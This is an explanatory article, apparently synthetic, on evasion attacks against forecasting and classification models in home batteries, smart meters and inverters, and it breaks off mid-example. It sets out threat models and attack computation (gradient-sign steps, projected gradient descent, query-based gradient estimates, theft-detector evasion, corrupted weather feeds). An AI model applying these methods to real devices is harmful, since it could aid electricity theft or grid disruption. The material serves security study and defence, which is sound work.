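# Evasion attacks on predictive models in distributed energy devices, and the defences against them

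## Predictive models on energy devices and what an evasion attack is

Distributed energy devices are small units that connect to the electricity grid at or near a customer's premises, such as solar inverters, home batteries, car chargers and smart meters. Many of them now run a trained model, a program that makes predictions from recent measurements using numerical parameters (also called weights) fitted to past data. The device or its utility then acts on the prediction. An evasion attack makes the model predict wrongly by altering the measurements, without changing the model itself.

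Security researchers encountered the problem early in spam filters, where carefully chosen changes to a message's text got it past the classifier, and later in image recognition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) review the same problem in power systems in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*. They credit Chen and colleagues with first asking whether neural networks that classify power quality or predict a building's energy use are also vulnerable.

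### A home battery as an example

In an example with invented numbers, a home battery's controller stores the household's average load for each of the past 24 hours, along with the outdoor temperature, and a small model uses them to forecast the next hour's load. The battery draws 3 kW while charging, and the owner's tariff adds a penalty for any hour in which the house draws more than 5 kW. The controller therefore charges the battery if the forecast is 2 kW or less, and waits otherwise. On a cold evening, the next hour's load will be 2.4 kW. With unaltered inputs, the model forecasts 2.3 kW and the battery waits. If somebody slightly changes the temperature and a few of the stored loads, the forecast drops to 1.9 kW, the battery charges, and the house draws 5.4 kW.

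Forecasters judge a model by its errors. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, and the root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides the size of each error by the size of the true value before averaging. For n forecasts ŷ of true values y, MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |y − ŷ| / |y|.

The unaltered forecast above is off by 4% and the altered one by 21%. MAPE is undefined when the true value is zero, as solar output is every night, so solar studies often divide the error by the installation's capacity instead. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those for load forecasts. A bigger problem for studying attacks is that average error is a poor guide to what the device did. On a mild night with a true load of 1 kW, an attacker could raise the forecast to 1.8 kW, an 80% error, without changing how the battery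 charges. The smaller 21% error cost the owner money because it moved the forecast across the 2 kW threshold.

### What the devices predict

A smart meter records a household's consumption at short intervals. It is part of the advanced metering infrastructure, which carries data in both directions between utility and customer (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid*, 2024). A solar inverter converts the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. A gateway connects such devices to one another and to the internet. Any of these is an edge device if it runs the predictive model itself, near the sensor, instead of sending the measurements to a data centre.

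| Task | Inputs | Output | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | Past consumption, often temperature | Consumption over the next hour or day | When to charge a battery or run a heater |
| Solar forecast | Past generation or local weather readings | Generation some hours ahead | How much power to store, export or buy |
| Battery charge estimate | Cell current, voltage and often temperature | Charge remaining | When to stop charging or discharging |
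| Appliance recognition | Current and voltage waveform at the meter | Which appliances are running, and their use | What the customer's app displays; which homes a utility counts as charging a car |
| Fault detection | Current waveform | Fault or normal | Whether to cut the power or send a crew |
| Theft detection | Series of meter readings | Genuine or tampered | Whether the utility investigates |
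| Control policy | Load, voltage, battery charge, price | An action, such as a charging rate | The device carries the action out |

Appliance recognition has spread furthest into ordinary homes. Landis+Gyr's *National Grid Crosses One Millionth Meter Mark* reports that the utility National Grid has installed a million of the company's newest meters, about a third of a planned rollout in New York and Massachusetts. An app by the firm Sense uses the meter's waveform readings to identify household devices, and National Grid's *Unlock the full potential of your smart meter* offers customers this appliance-by-appliance view. A second Sense app detects car charging. Sense's *Proving EV Charging Visibility with Grid-edge Intelligence* reports that the app recognised all 41 vehicle types in a pilot covering 22,029 meter-days (one meter observed for one day), and the utility is now moving it into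 a managed-charging programme. Itron (2026), a rival meter maker, says it has shipped more than 16 million meters with edge computing. These meters can run such applications, but the figure does not show how many run a trained model.

Fault detectors are on the market too. An electric arc, a discharge across a damaged cable or loose connector, can start a fire without drawing enough current to trip a fuse. According to pv magazine's *Preventing fires with AI*, Huawei says its inverters recognise arcs on local chips and cut the power within 400 milliseconds, against the 2.5 seconds that the industry standard allows. Most of the models that Texas Instruments offers in *DC Arc Fault Detection* have only 200 to 13,000 parameters. One version takes 1,024 successive samples of the current, converts them into a frequency spectrum, keeps 256 numbers from it and classifies the current as arc or normal.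 It scored 100% on one set of recorded arcs, while a larger model scored 95% on another set. Detectors for faults on the distribution grid are newer. Rogerson (2026), in *Sense embeds grid fault detection in smart meters*, reported the announcement of one in February 2026, and Itron promised the first uses of its own outage-detection product within the year.

Forecasting models have run on real energy hardware mainly in trials. In *On-Device Training of PV Power Forecasting Models in a Smart Meter*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained solar forecasting models on a mass-produced meter that was not designed for the purpose, using 15-minute records from six households in a village microgrid. They had no weather data, so the models predicted output 24 hours ahead from past output alone. One model, an ensemble of decision trees, took 200 to 270 seconds to train on the meter, compared with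 less than a second on a desktop PC. Its error was within 0.2 percentage points of the PC version's for every household.

*A Low-Cost IoT Device for Environmental Monitoring and Embedded Solar Forecasting* (Lara Pinal, Das and Schlüter, 2026) describes a much smaller machine, a $65 box on a rooftop in Zapopan, Mexico. It holds a neural network of 3,011 parameters (11.8 KB). The network takes 288 numbers (a day of temperature, humidity and light readings at 15-minute intervals) and forecasts the voltage of a small solar panel over the coming day. The box ran on its own for 31 days with no cloud connection. Over the 28 days that the researchers could score, the network's daytime voltage forecasts were off by 0.30 V on average, on a scale from 0 to 6.4 V. Repeating the previous day's values would have been off by 0.21 V. The trial is good evidence that such a forecaster can run on a cheap chip,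 but weaker evidence that it is useful in a dry, sunny season.

Both of those systems learn from data collected on site. *TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) avoids that step with a general forecasting model that predicts whatever signal the device measures. The model has 146,505 parameters and runs on a microcontroller, a single-chip computer of the kind found in appliances. A manufacturer could save a great deal of work by loading the same model onto an entire product line, but devices in thousands of homes would then share one set of weights.

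Battery charge estimation relies more on older methods than its research papers suggest. A battery's remaining charge can't be measured directly, so software has to infer it. In *Neural network-based identification of state-space switching nonlinear systems* (2025), for instance, small networks with six neurons per layer infer it from current and voltage alone. Accuracy in the laboratory is high, and *nBMS, a Neuromorphic Battery Management System with a Silicon-Validated Spiking State-of-Charge Core* (2026) cites a neural estimator with a mean absolute error of 0.57% at fixed temperature. But the same paper calls older methods the "embedded workhorse". These combine a circuit model of the battery with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate with each new measurement. Most neural studies also rest on laboratory data, as *A Deep Learning Model for Battery State Prediction towards Intelligent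 Energy Management* (2026) notes. Attacks on neural charge estimators may therefore have few targets in the field at present.

Theft detection on the device itself is still a proposal in the literature cited here. Omara and Kantarci (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Detection Frameworks for Vehicle-to-Microgrid Services in Edge Computing*, shrank a detector of falsified meter readings from 20 MB to 1.3 MB for edge hardware, but they tested it in simulation. Control policies are somewhat closer to deployment. Zhang and colleagues list research that applies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to voltage control, household demand response and battery management. Huang and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which put simpler models on a smart meter to regulate solar voltage.

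### Why the model sits on the device, and what that costs

Delay is the most obvious reason to run the model on the device. According to Electronic Design's *Applying Edge AI to DC Arc Fault Detection (Part 3)*, by the Texas Instruments engineer Adithya Thonse, an arc detector has less than a millisecond for each prediction, and a round trip to a data centre would take many times longer. Bandwidth is another reason. In one of Texas Instruments' arc datasets, the current is sampled 313,000 times a second, which is far more data than a utility would want to collect from every roof. Huang and colleagues were concerned with a village that had an unreliable link to the control centre, no storage and weak support from the main grid. A forecast that depends on the link may be missing there just when the owner needs it.

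Privacy also matters, because a household's load curve shows when people are at home. In *A privacy-preserving edge data aggregation for TinyML energy forecasting in households*, Komin and Boiko (2025) describe a home energy system designed to keep those data in the home. Its load forecaster produces a forecast in under half a millisecond, with a root-mean-square error of 0.211 kWh. It takes up 800 kB on disk and uses up to 20 MB of working memory, which suits a phone or a small home computer.

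The microcontroller in the Zapopan box has 520 KB of working memory, while Huang and colleagues' smart meter had 984 MB, nearly two thousand times as much. *Dynamic Loss Balancing for Joint SOH and RUL Prediction of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) gives 512 KB to 2 MB as typical for the embedded chips that would run a battery model in a car. The term "edge device" covers this whole range, so a defence that fits easily on the meter may need more memory than the microcontroller has.

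Quantisation is the usual way to make a model fit on a device. It stores the weights, and usually does the arithmetic, in low-precision numbers, typically 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The weights then need a quarter of the memory and the chip computes faster, but rounding errors can lower accuracy and may also change how the model responds to an attack.

Model updates come slowly. Thonse advises makers of arc detectors to gather field data, retrain, recompile and push out new firmware, and each round takes engineering time and testing. Meters on a utility's own network are easier to update, and Sense says it will keep sending model updates to its car-charging detector. An inverter whose owner never connected it to the internet may run its original model for as long as it is in use. Meanwhile, the device sits in a garage or on an outside wall, where the owner, an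 installer or a stranger can get at the hardware and its sensors.

### What counts as an evasion attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker controls and when. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to a model already in use, so that the input stays similar to the original but yields a different prediction.

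Let f be the model and x the unaltered input, which for the home battery consists of 24 hourly loads and a temperature. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, so the controller computes f(x + δ) instead of f(x). A perturbation budget, often written ε, limits the size of δ. For example, it might allow each reading to change by at most 3%. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A forecaster doesn't output labels, so researchers measure how far the forecast moves, |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, or check whether it crosses a threshold at which the device acts differently.

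For images, "similar" usually means that a person cannot see the change. Zhang and colleagues point out that this standard is too loose for power systems, where an altered reading also has to pass automatic checks and agree with the physics of the grid. For example, a thief who reports half of a household's true consumption has falsified the data, but a theft detector may well notice. Omara and Kantarci describe evasion as shaping the false reading so that the classifier passes it as benign.

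Poisoning happens earlier than evasion: the attacker corrupts the training data, so the finished model makes errors even on accurate inputs. If someone added months of false evening loads to the battery model's training records, the controller would misjudge evening loads even if every sensor worked correctly. The distinction is less clear for devices that keep learning after installation. The Zapopan box adjusts its weights once a day using the same stored readings that feed its forecasts, so a tampered sensor could distort both today's forecast and tomorrow's model.

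Model theft, or extraction, means working out a model's parameters or structure, for instance by sending it many inputs and recording its outputs. Theft alone does not cause wrong predictions, but an attacker can use the stolen copy to prepare an evasion attack.

An attacker who controls the battery's firmware, or the account that sends it commands, doesn't need an evasion attack, because they can tell the battery to charge regardless of the forecast. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. A platform attack and an evasion attack can occur together. For example, an intruder might break into a weather service, which is ordinary hacking, and change only the temperature it sends to the battery, which is an evasion attack.

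Errors are common even without an attacker. The thermometer in the Zapopan box is accurate to half a degree, but it sits inside the enclosure, and in the afternoon sun it recorded up to 53 °C. Near the end of the trial the clock reset itself, so the solar peak appeared at about five in the morning, and Lara Pinal and colleagues had to leave three days out of their scores. Thonse warns that an arc detector's accuracy can drop from 99.9% in the laboratory to the low 80s in the field because of different cables, heat and electrical interference.

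A bad prediction is therefore poor evidence of an attack. A home battery with its thermometer in direct sun could charge at the wrong hour, just as the one in the example did. But the error caused by the sun doesn't depend on the model, while an attacker looks for the change that moves the forecast most. So an experiment meant to show an attack at work has to compare it with random noise of the same size.

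## Threat models: who could alter which input, knowing what

To make the home battery charge at the wrong hour, an attacker needed access to a temperature reading and several stored loads, a way to work out which changes would lower the forecast, and a motive. A threat model states such assumptions about the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the model, their access to its inputs, and the limits on what they can change. The measured results of an attack hold only for the attacker the researchers assumed. A 20% rise in forecast error is much more alarming if a stranger could cause it from abroad than if they would have to open every meter.

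### Goals

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and a targeted attack succeeds if the label is the one the attacker chose. NIST also defines evasion as changing the class that a model assigns to a sample. These definitions don't suit forecasts, which are numbers. A forecast is nearly always slightly wrong even without an attack, so error alone can't count as the attacker's success, and there are no classes from which to choose a target.

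*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) proposed three categories of attack on numerical predictions. Let L measure how far a forecast is from another value, such as by the squared difference, and let y be the true value.

- An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as the budget allows: maximise L(f(x + δ), y).
- A semi-targeted attack does the same but keeps the forecast within bounds that the attacker sets: maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b.
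- A targeted attack brings the forecast as close as possible to values y* that the attacker chose: minimise L(f(x + δ), y*).

In the battery example, the true load was 2.4 kW and the battery rightly waited. An untargeted attack might push the forecast up to 5 kW, but this large error would have no effect because the battery would still wait. A semi-targeted attack with bounds of 1.6 and 2 kW would make the battery charge, and the forecast would still look like an ordinary evening. Targeted attacks matter more when a model forecasts a whole day at once. An attacker could then move the evening peak two hours later and leave the rest of the curve unchanged.

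A classifier also has a decision boundary, so an attacker can look for the smallest change that crosses it, as *Fre-CW* (2025) points out. A forecaster has no such boundary, but the device that uses the forecast may have one, such as the battery's 2 kW rule. If the controller instead set the charging rate in proportion to the forecast, even a small forecast error would change the rate, and a larger error would change it more.

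An attacker's motive determines which kind of attack makes sense. Someone who wants to profit in the market needs errors in a known direction, so Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, let their attacker choose whether to raise or lower the forecast. Someone who wants to cause disruption also needs errors in a known direction, and needs them on many devices at once.

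An energy thief, by contrast, wants to under-report consumption without being detected. Li, Yang and Sun (2020), in *SearchFromFree*, wrote the thief's problem as choosing false readings a₁, a₂, … that minimise their sum, subject to the theft detector labelling them normal and no reading being negative. The household's true consumption does not appear in this problem, so the false readings need not be close to it.

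### Access

NIST groups every way of altering a deployed model's inputs under one capability, "testing data control". That category is too broad for energy devices, because it covers both warming a single wall thermometer and corrupting a weather service with a hundred thousand subscribers.

Anyone who can get close to a sensor can tamper with it, including the owner, a visitor, an installer or, for an outdoor unit, a passer-by. Warming a thermometer or shading a light sensor takes no hacking. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the sensor correctly measures a condition that somebody created. But such tampering is imprecise. A person could hardly keep a thermometer 0.7 degrees too warm at nine o'clock and 0.4 degrees too cool at ten. It also affects only one device, or the few that share the sensor.

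Tampering with the wiring between the sensor and the chip offers much finer control. Someone who opens the enclosure and inserts electronics there could replace each reading with an exact value of their choice, as the formulas above assume. The owner, an installer or a repair technician could do this, but they would have to open each device separately.

A gateway passes readings among a household's devices and to the outside, so an intruder there could alter the inputs of every device in the home. According to Zhang and colleagues, makers publish the documentation of commercial communication protocols, which helps an intruder intercept and rewrite messages between two devices. A vendor's remote-management account might give access to thousands of gateways at once, but whoever held that account could probably command the batteries directly.

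Remote feeds of weather and prices come from outside the home. Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who can change only the temperatures in such a feed. They reasoned that a grid operator keeps its trained model safe but has to get its weather data from someone else. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks* (2025) likewise contrasts an operator's internal measurements with weather data that cross external channels, and *Forecasting Fails* (2025) adds that some third-party data providers may be less secure.

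Tampering with the feed at the provider affects every subscriber, while tampering on the link to one house affects only that house. Neither affects devices that take no feed, including the Zapopan box and the village meters of Huang and colleagues, which both forecast from local readings alone.

Finally, the household's own consumption is an input. An owner can falsify the meter's readings, as Li and colleagues assume, or change how they use electricity. For example, running the oven at an odd hour adds true readings to the load history, which may shift the next day's forecasts. Checks for forged data would not detect this, because the readings are true. However, the owner pays for the electricity and affects only their own devices.

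### From one meter to a fleet

A thief who alters one meter can avoid paying at most one household's bill. In the Irish smart-meter records that Li and colleagues used, normal consumption averaged 32 kWh a day. The utility loses that money, but the grid still operates normally.

A corrupted feed is different because it pushes many forecasts the same way. Suppose the forecast for each of 10,000 homes is typically off by 0.4 kW. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total is off by about √10,000 × 0.4 = 40 kW. If a false temperature lowers every forecast by 0.4 kW, the total is off by 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000 kW, a hundred times as much.

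The effect on the grid is smaller than this suggests, because batteries act on thresholds. Under the 2 kW rule, lowering the forecast by 0.4 kW changes the decision only in homes whose unaltered forecast is between 2 and 2.4 kW. A home at 1 kW would have charged anyway, and a home at 4 kW still waits. If a tenth of the homes fall in that band, 1,000 batteries start drawing 3 kW each, which adds 3 MW to demand. Multiplying one battery's response by the number sold would give 30 MW.

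Zhang and colleagues also point out that weather forecasts are public, so people can easily notice when one has changed. To avoid detection, an attacker could corrupt the observations from which all the forecasts start.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) studied this case in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* and described their threat model in unusual detail. The attacker might aim to cause economic harm by falsifying wind forecasts, or physical harm by hiding a storm from the forecast. To gain access, the attacker either breaks into a polar-orbiting satellite or is a hostile government that already runs one. They assume the attacker knows the model completely, which is reasonable because developers generally publish the leading weather models. The attacker's changes to the observations must average zero and stay within the normal noise of each variable.

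Changing less than 0.1% of the measurements given to Google's weather model GenCast was enough to make it forecast false extreme weather at chosen places. A single polar-orbiting satellite supplies a larger share than that. However, the researchers altered the gridded data that enter the model, not a satellite's raw signal. A real attacker's changes would first have to survive the step that combines observations from nearly a hundred satellites and many other sources. False weather data would change a home's load forecast only to the extent that that forecast depends on the weather.

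### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and parameters. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box, such as an attacker who knows the structure but not the parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that most studies of attacks on power-system models assume an attacker with complete information about the grid and the model's inputs, and very few assume a limited one. White-box tests help find the worst case, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary intruder could do.

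An attacker who lacks knowledge of the model can query it, trying many inputs and inferring from the outputs how it responds. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An online service can answer that many quickly, and Chen and colleagues justify their query-based attack by pointing to companies that sell forecasts as a service. Querying an installed battery is much slower. If it makes one forecast an hour, 1,000 queries take about six weeks. The attacker may also see only whether the battery charged, not the forecast itself.

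The other way is to build a surrogate model, attack it, and hope that the attack transfers to the target. Li and colleagues' thief trains a surrogate theft detector on other people's meter readings. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) measured how much less effective an attack is when it relies on a surrogate. They attacked four types of neural network on electricity consumption data, changing each reading by at most 10%. The mean squared error rose by 26% on average when the attacker knew the target model, and by 8% when the attacker used a surrogate of a different type.

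Identical firmware removes much of that loss. Somebody who buys one battery has a copy of the model in every other battery of the same version, so Chen and colleagues' assumption that the operator keeps the model safe no longer holds. A buyer who can read the parameters out of the chip has white-box knowledge of the whole product line. If the maker has locked the memory, the buyer can still feed the unit inputs on a bench as fast as it accepts them, so 1,000 queries might take minutes instead of weeks. For such an attacker, the 26% in Su and colleagues' experiment is a better guide than the 8%.

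This exposure depends on how the maker trains the model. It is greatest for a general forecaster such as TinyCast if a manufacturer loads the same weights onto every device it sells. Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each household, so the model in a neighbour's meter would serve only as a surrogate. The Zapopan box starts with common weights but adjusts them every day, so a copy of the original gradually becomes less informative.

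An attacker who knows the battery's firmware and its model still has to reach each house to alter the inputs, unless the devices share a temperature feed. Even with a shared feed, the attacker can't see the load data stored in each home, and so needs a single false temperature curve that works on most of them. NIST describes "universal" perturbations for images, where one small pattern changes the labels of most pictures. A similar attack on load forecasts is plausible because a falsely mild evening should lower the forecast in nearly every electrically heated home.

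### Limits

Researchers usually write the perturbation budget as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p determines how they measure the change δ. With p = 0 they count the altered inputs, with p = 1 they add up the sizes of the changes, and with p = ∞ they take the size of the largest change. If an attacker shifts three of the battery's stored loads by 0.2 kW each, the three measures give 3, 0.6 kW and 0.2 kW. Chen and colleagues choose among them according to the detection method the attacker must evade.

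The scale matters as much as the measure. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) rescales household power data so that the lowest reading is 0 and the highest is 1, then allows changes of 0.05 to 0.15. In a home that peaks at 10 kW, 0.05 is half a kilowatt, which may be more than the house uses at three in the morning. Su and colleagues' limit of 10% of each reading avoids this problem and also rules out false solar output at night, because 10% of zero is zero. But a percentage limit makes no sense for temperature, because the change it allows depends on the unit. At 2 °C it allows a change of 0.2 degrees, or more than 27 degrees if the software stores the temperature in kelvin.

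Physics also limits an attacker in ways that a numerical budget doesn't capture. Apart from losses, the power that a home takes from the grid, its panels and its discharging battery must equal the power that it uses, exports and stores. An attacker who lowers only the load reading breaks that balance. A residual test could detect this, but a battery that never compares its inputs would miss it. Zhang and colleagues point out that pixels in an image have no such ties to one another. They cite work in which physical constraints made models that assess a grid's security harder to fool, and they warn that an attacker who can't reach certain sensors may find no workable attack.

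Readings from related sensors also tend to change together. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a threat model for two radiation-loss monitors at CERN's particle accelerator. Each change combines a part shared by both monitors with a part specific to one of them, and each part has its own maximum for each monitor. The paper reports that plain numerical limits on the changes could give a badly wrong estimate of the model's robustness. A threat model for solar panels on neighbouring roofs would need a similar structure, because their output falls together when a cloud passes.

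Time also restricts the attacker, because a load reading stays in the battery's 24-hour window for 24 successive forecasts and the attacker can't give it a new false value each time. A change that helps the attacker at six o'clock might work against them at nine. Su and colleagues observe that earlier attacks on forecasters ignored this and calculated a separate change for every window. Their own method uses one value per reading, but it tunes that value using later readings. A live attacker wouldn't have those readings, so even the 26% is probably too high for one.

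Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues consider an attacker in conditions closer to live operation, who works on data as they arrive and alters fewer than 10% of the time steps. An attacker on the wiring of an arc detector would have much less time, less than a millisecond for each prediction.

NIST's list of common data types covers images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables, but not series of sensor readings. The nearest match is its discussion of cybersecurity, where researchers found that attack methods from image recognition produced inputs, such as network traffic, that could not occur in reality. A load curve that breaks the energy balance is impossible in the same way.

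### Does a small change go undetected?

Image research uses the standard that a change must be too small for a person to see. That standard is of little use for a battery, because any checks on its inputs are done by software, which may flag an input for reasons other than the size of the change.

Li and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that a change to the readings need not be small to go undetected. When a simulated thief scaled down the true readings, it had to report over 20 of the 32 kWh to get past the detectors more than 65% of the time. When the thief instead started from readings near zero and adjusted them until a surrogate model labelled them normal, the best detector flagged only about 20% of them, although its accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.5%. The same detector flagged more than 95% of random readings, whatever their size, so the pattern over the day mattered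 more than the amount. The surrogate's task was easy, though, because Li and colleagues drew its training data from the same Irish records as the detector's, with some overlap.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested a detector of attacks on load forecasts. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of attacks it flags with the share of its alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). With the same simple attack method and budget of 0.05, the score was 0.37 when the attacker didn't choose when to attack and 0.17 when the attacker did. Tripling the budget of the unselective attack lowered the score to 0.27, so larger changes were harder to detect, but they were easier to detect on a second dataset, from 25 homes in Texas.

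The paper's rule picks the moments with the widest prediction intervals, which normally indicate uncertainty, yet the paper describes these as the moments when the forecaster is most confident. Many of them fall in demand peaks. The false readings may have escaped notice because demand is erratic at those times anyway.

Small changes stayed hidden in Imgrund and colleagues' study, where even a detector working under ideal conditions found fewer than 3.1% of the attacks. They limited changes to each weather variable according to its noise, so "small" meant small compared with errors that forecasters already expect. This is a sounder basis than a round number such as 5%, but it can permit large changes. If a thermometer regularly reads 20 degrees too high in the sun, a false reading 20 degrees too high will look normal on a sunny afternoon.

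Real attackers may not try to minimise their changes to the input. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images instead of calculated perturbations.

### Four realistic attackers

The table leaves out anyone who can already command the devices directly.

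| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Main limits | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | A lower bill | Readings from their own meter | A surrogate trained on other people's readings | No negative readings; the daily pattern must look normal to the detector | One |
| Installer or visitor with a grudge | Make a battery or inverter act at the wrong time | Sensor, wiring or gateway | Possibly complete, after studying another unit of the same model | Needs a visit; the home's readings may have to agree with one another | One home per visit |
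| Intruder at a weather or price service, perhaps working for a trader | Shift demand in a chosen direction at a chosen hour | The shared feed only | Possibly complete for shared firmware, but not the loads stored in each home | One change has to work on most homes; other public forecasts may expose it | Every subscribing device whose model uses the feed |
| Government that operates weather satellites | Disruption in another country | Weather observations before any forecast exists | Complete for published weather models, little about home devices | Changes must stay within normal noise and survive blending with other sources | Potentially every device in a region that relies on the affected forecasts |

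## Theory: how a harmful input is computed and what can be proved against it

A threat model specifies which inputs an attacker can change and by how much. These limits define a set S of permitted perturbations, which the attacker searches for the most harmful one. An untargeted attacker looks for the δ in S that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the model, x is the original input and y is the correct output. A targeted attacker looks for the δ in S that minimises L(f(x + δ), y*), where y* is the output the attacker wants.

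Chen and colleagues point out that computing an attack mirrors training. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights to reduce its error on fixed data. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the data to increase the error, so the software that trains a model can also compute attacks on it.

S is usually a box, in which each input may move up or down by at most its own limit. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, instead allow any change that doesn't set off a detector more often than usual. They argue that the need to avoid detection constrains real attackers more than any fixed size limit does. Their set can contain very large changes, like those made by the energy thief in Li and colleagues' work.

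### Following the gradient

The gradient ∇ₓL is a list with one number per input. Each number is a slope: how fast the loss rises as that input rises and the others stay put. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the slopes:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the unaltered input, x′ the altered one, f(x) the forecast, y the true value, L the loss and ε the budget. The sign function gives +1 for a positive slope, −1 for a negative slope and 0 for no slope. Every input with a nonzero slope therefore moves by its full budget in the direction that makes the forecast worse. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with y* and subtracts the step.

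A single step works well if the slopes stay about the same across the whole box, but in a neural network they may not. Suppose a load model responds to temperature only below 10 °C. At 11 °C the slope is zero, so the one-step attacker leaves the thermometer alone, even if a change of 2 degrees would have had an effect. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

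x⁽⁰⁾ = x

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. Clip(z) = min(x + ε, max(x − ε, z)) moves any value that has left the box back to the nearest permitted one.

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, used ten such steps against forecasts of German electricity prices. Each step was 4ε/30, so the ten add up to a third more than the budget, and an input can still reach the edge of the box after one step in the wrong direction. Kortmann and Cramer preferred this to the one-step method, whose changes are spiky and fairly easy to spot. They acknowledge that ten steps may not find the worst point in the box.

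Heinrich and colleagues adapted the method to semi-targeted attacks by subtracting a penalty from the loss. The penalty is 1,000 times a measure of how far the forecast lies outside the attacker's chosen bounds.

Physical rules are harder to include in an attack than a box constraint, which limits each input separately. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict where a car will drive next. After each gradient step, they replace the altered path with the nearest one in a set of paths chosen so that a real car could drive them. Kortmann and Cramer used only the box constraint during the calculation, then deleted any changes to solar output at night and set negative load, wind and solar values to zero. This is easier but probably weakens the attack somewhat, because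 the remaining changes were calculated to work together with the deleted ones.

### Attacks without the true value or the gradient

The loss compares the forecast with the true value y. When a battery forecasts the next hour's load, y isn't known yet, so the attacker needs a stand-in. Kortmann and Cramer use the model's own forecast from the unaltered inputs, plus a little random noise. Without the noise, the squared error would start at its minimum of zero, where all the slopes are also zero, so the first step wouldn't change the inputs.

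With this stand-in, the attacker maximises the change in the forecast rather than its error. If the unaltered forecast was 0.3 kW too low, an attack that raises it by 0.3 kW makes it perfect. For a model that forecasts a single number, the random noise also determines whether the attack pushes the forecast up or down. A targeted attack avoids both problems because the attacker chooses the target y*. For their target, Kortmann and Cramer reflect the day's forecast prices about their mean and triple the swings, so that expensive hours look cheap.

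An attacker who can't read the weights can't calculate the gradient, but can estimate it from queries. Chen and colleagues nudge one input at a time up and down by a small amount η and compare the two forecasts:

∂f/∂xₖ ≈ [f(x + η·eₖ) − f(x − η·eₖ)] / 2η

where eₖ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position k. This takes two queries per input. A battery model with 24 loads and a temperature needs 50 queries for each step, or 500 for a ten-step attack. That is slow on an installed battery but quick on a second unit on a bench. If its chip computes in 8-bit integers, a small nudge may not change the output at all, and the estimated slope is zero.

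Alternatively, the attacker trains a surrogate model and uses its gradient in place of the target's. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on forecasts of Switzerland's total load, changing temperatures by up to 4 °F. Against a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads its inputs in sequence and keeps a running memory, estimated gradients raised the MAPE from 1.5% to 11.9%, and surrogate gradients raised it to 9.0%. Against a simpler network, the two approaches produced similar MAPEs of 13.1% and 12.7%. The surrogates had an advantage, though, because they were trained on the same data as the targets.

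Anand and Pappas found an attack that uses no gradient. Their forecaster predicts a customer's electricity use over the next 12 hours from the previous 84. Because the forecaster behaves almost linearly for small changes, multiplying the whole history by a factor multiplies the forecast by roughly the same factor. The attacker picks a factor that leaves the forecast error just below the alarm level. The errors were in the same range as those from gradient attacks with small and moderate step sizes. But calculating the factor requires the customer's true future consumption, which a live attacker wouldn't have.

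Gradient attacks can also fail on a model that isn't safe. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) tested general-purpose forecasters. Projected gradient descent raised the errors of one, TimesFM, to as much as 50 times their normal level. It had little effect on another, TimeMoE, but black-box attacks on that model still worked. The paper suggests this is probably because TimeMoE routes its inputs among several sub-networks, which disrupts the gradient. Researchers use the term gradient masking when a model looks robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack.

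A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the result of that attack. Only a proof can put an upper limit on the worst case, because a failed attack shows very little.

### A linear model, in one home and in 10,000

For a linear model, the worst case needs no search. In another example with invented numbers, a battery controller forecasts the next hour's load as

f = 0.6 × last hour's load + 0.3 × yesterday's load at the same hour − 0.04 × temperature + a constant,

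with loads in kW and temperature in °C, so that each degree of cold adds 0.04 kW. The attacker may change each load by up to 0.1 kW and the temperature by up to 2 degrees. To lower the forecast as far as possible, they reduce both loads and raise the temperature, each by the full amount:

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 2 = 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.17 kW

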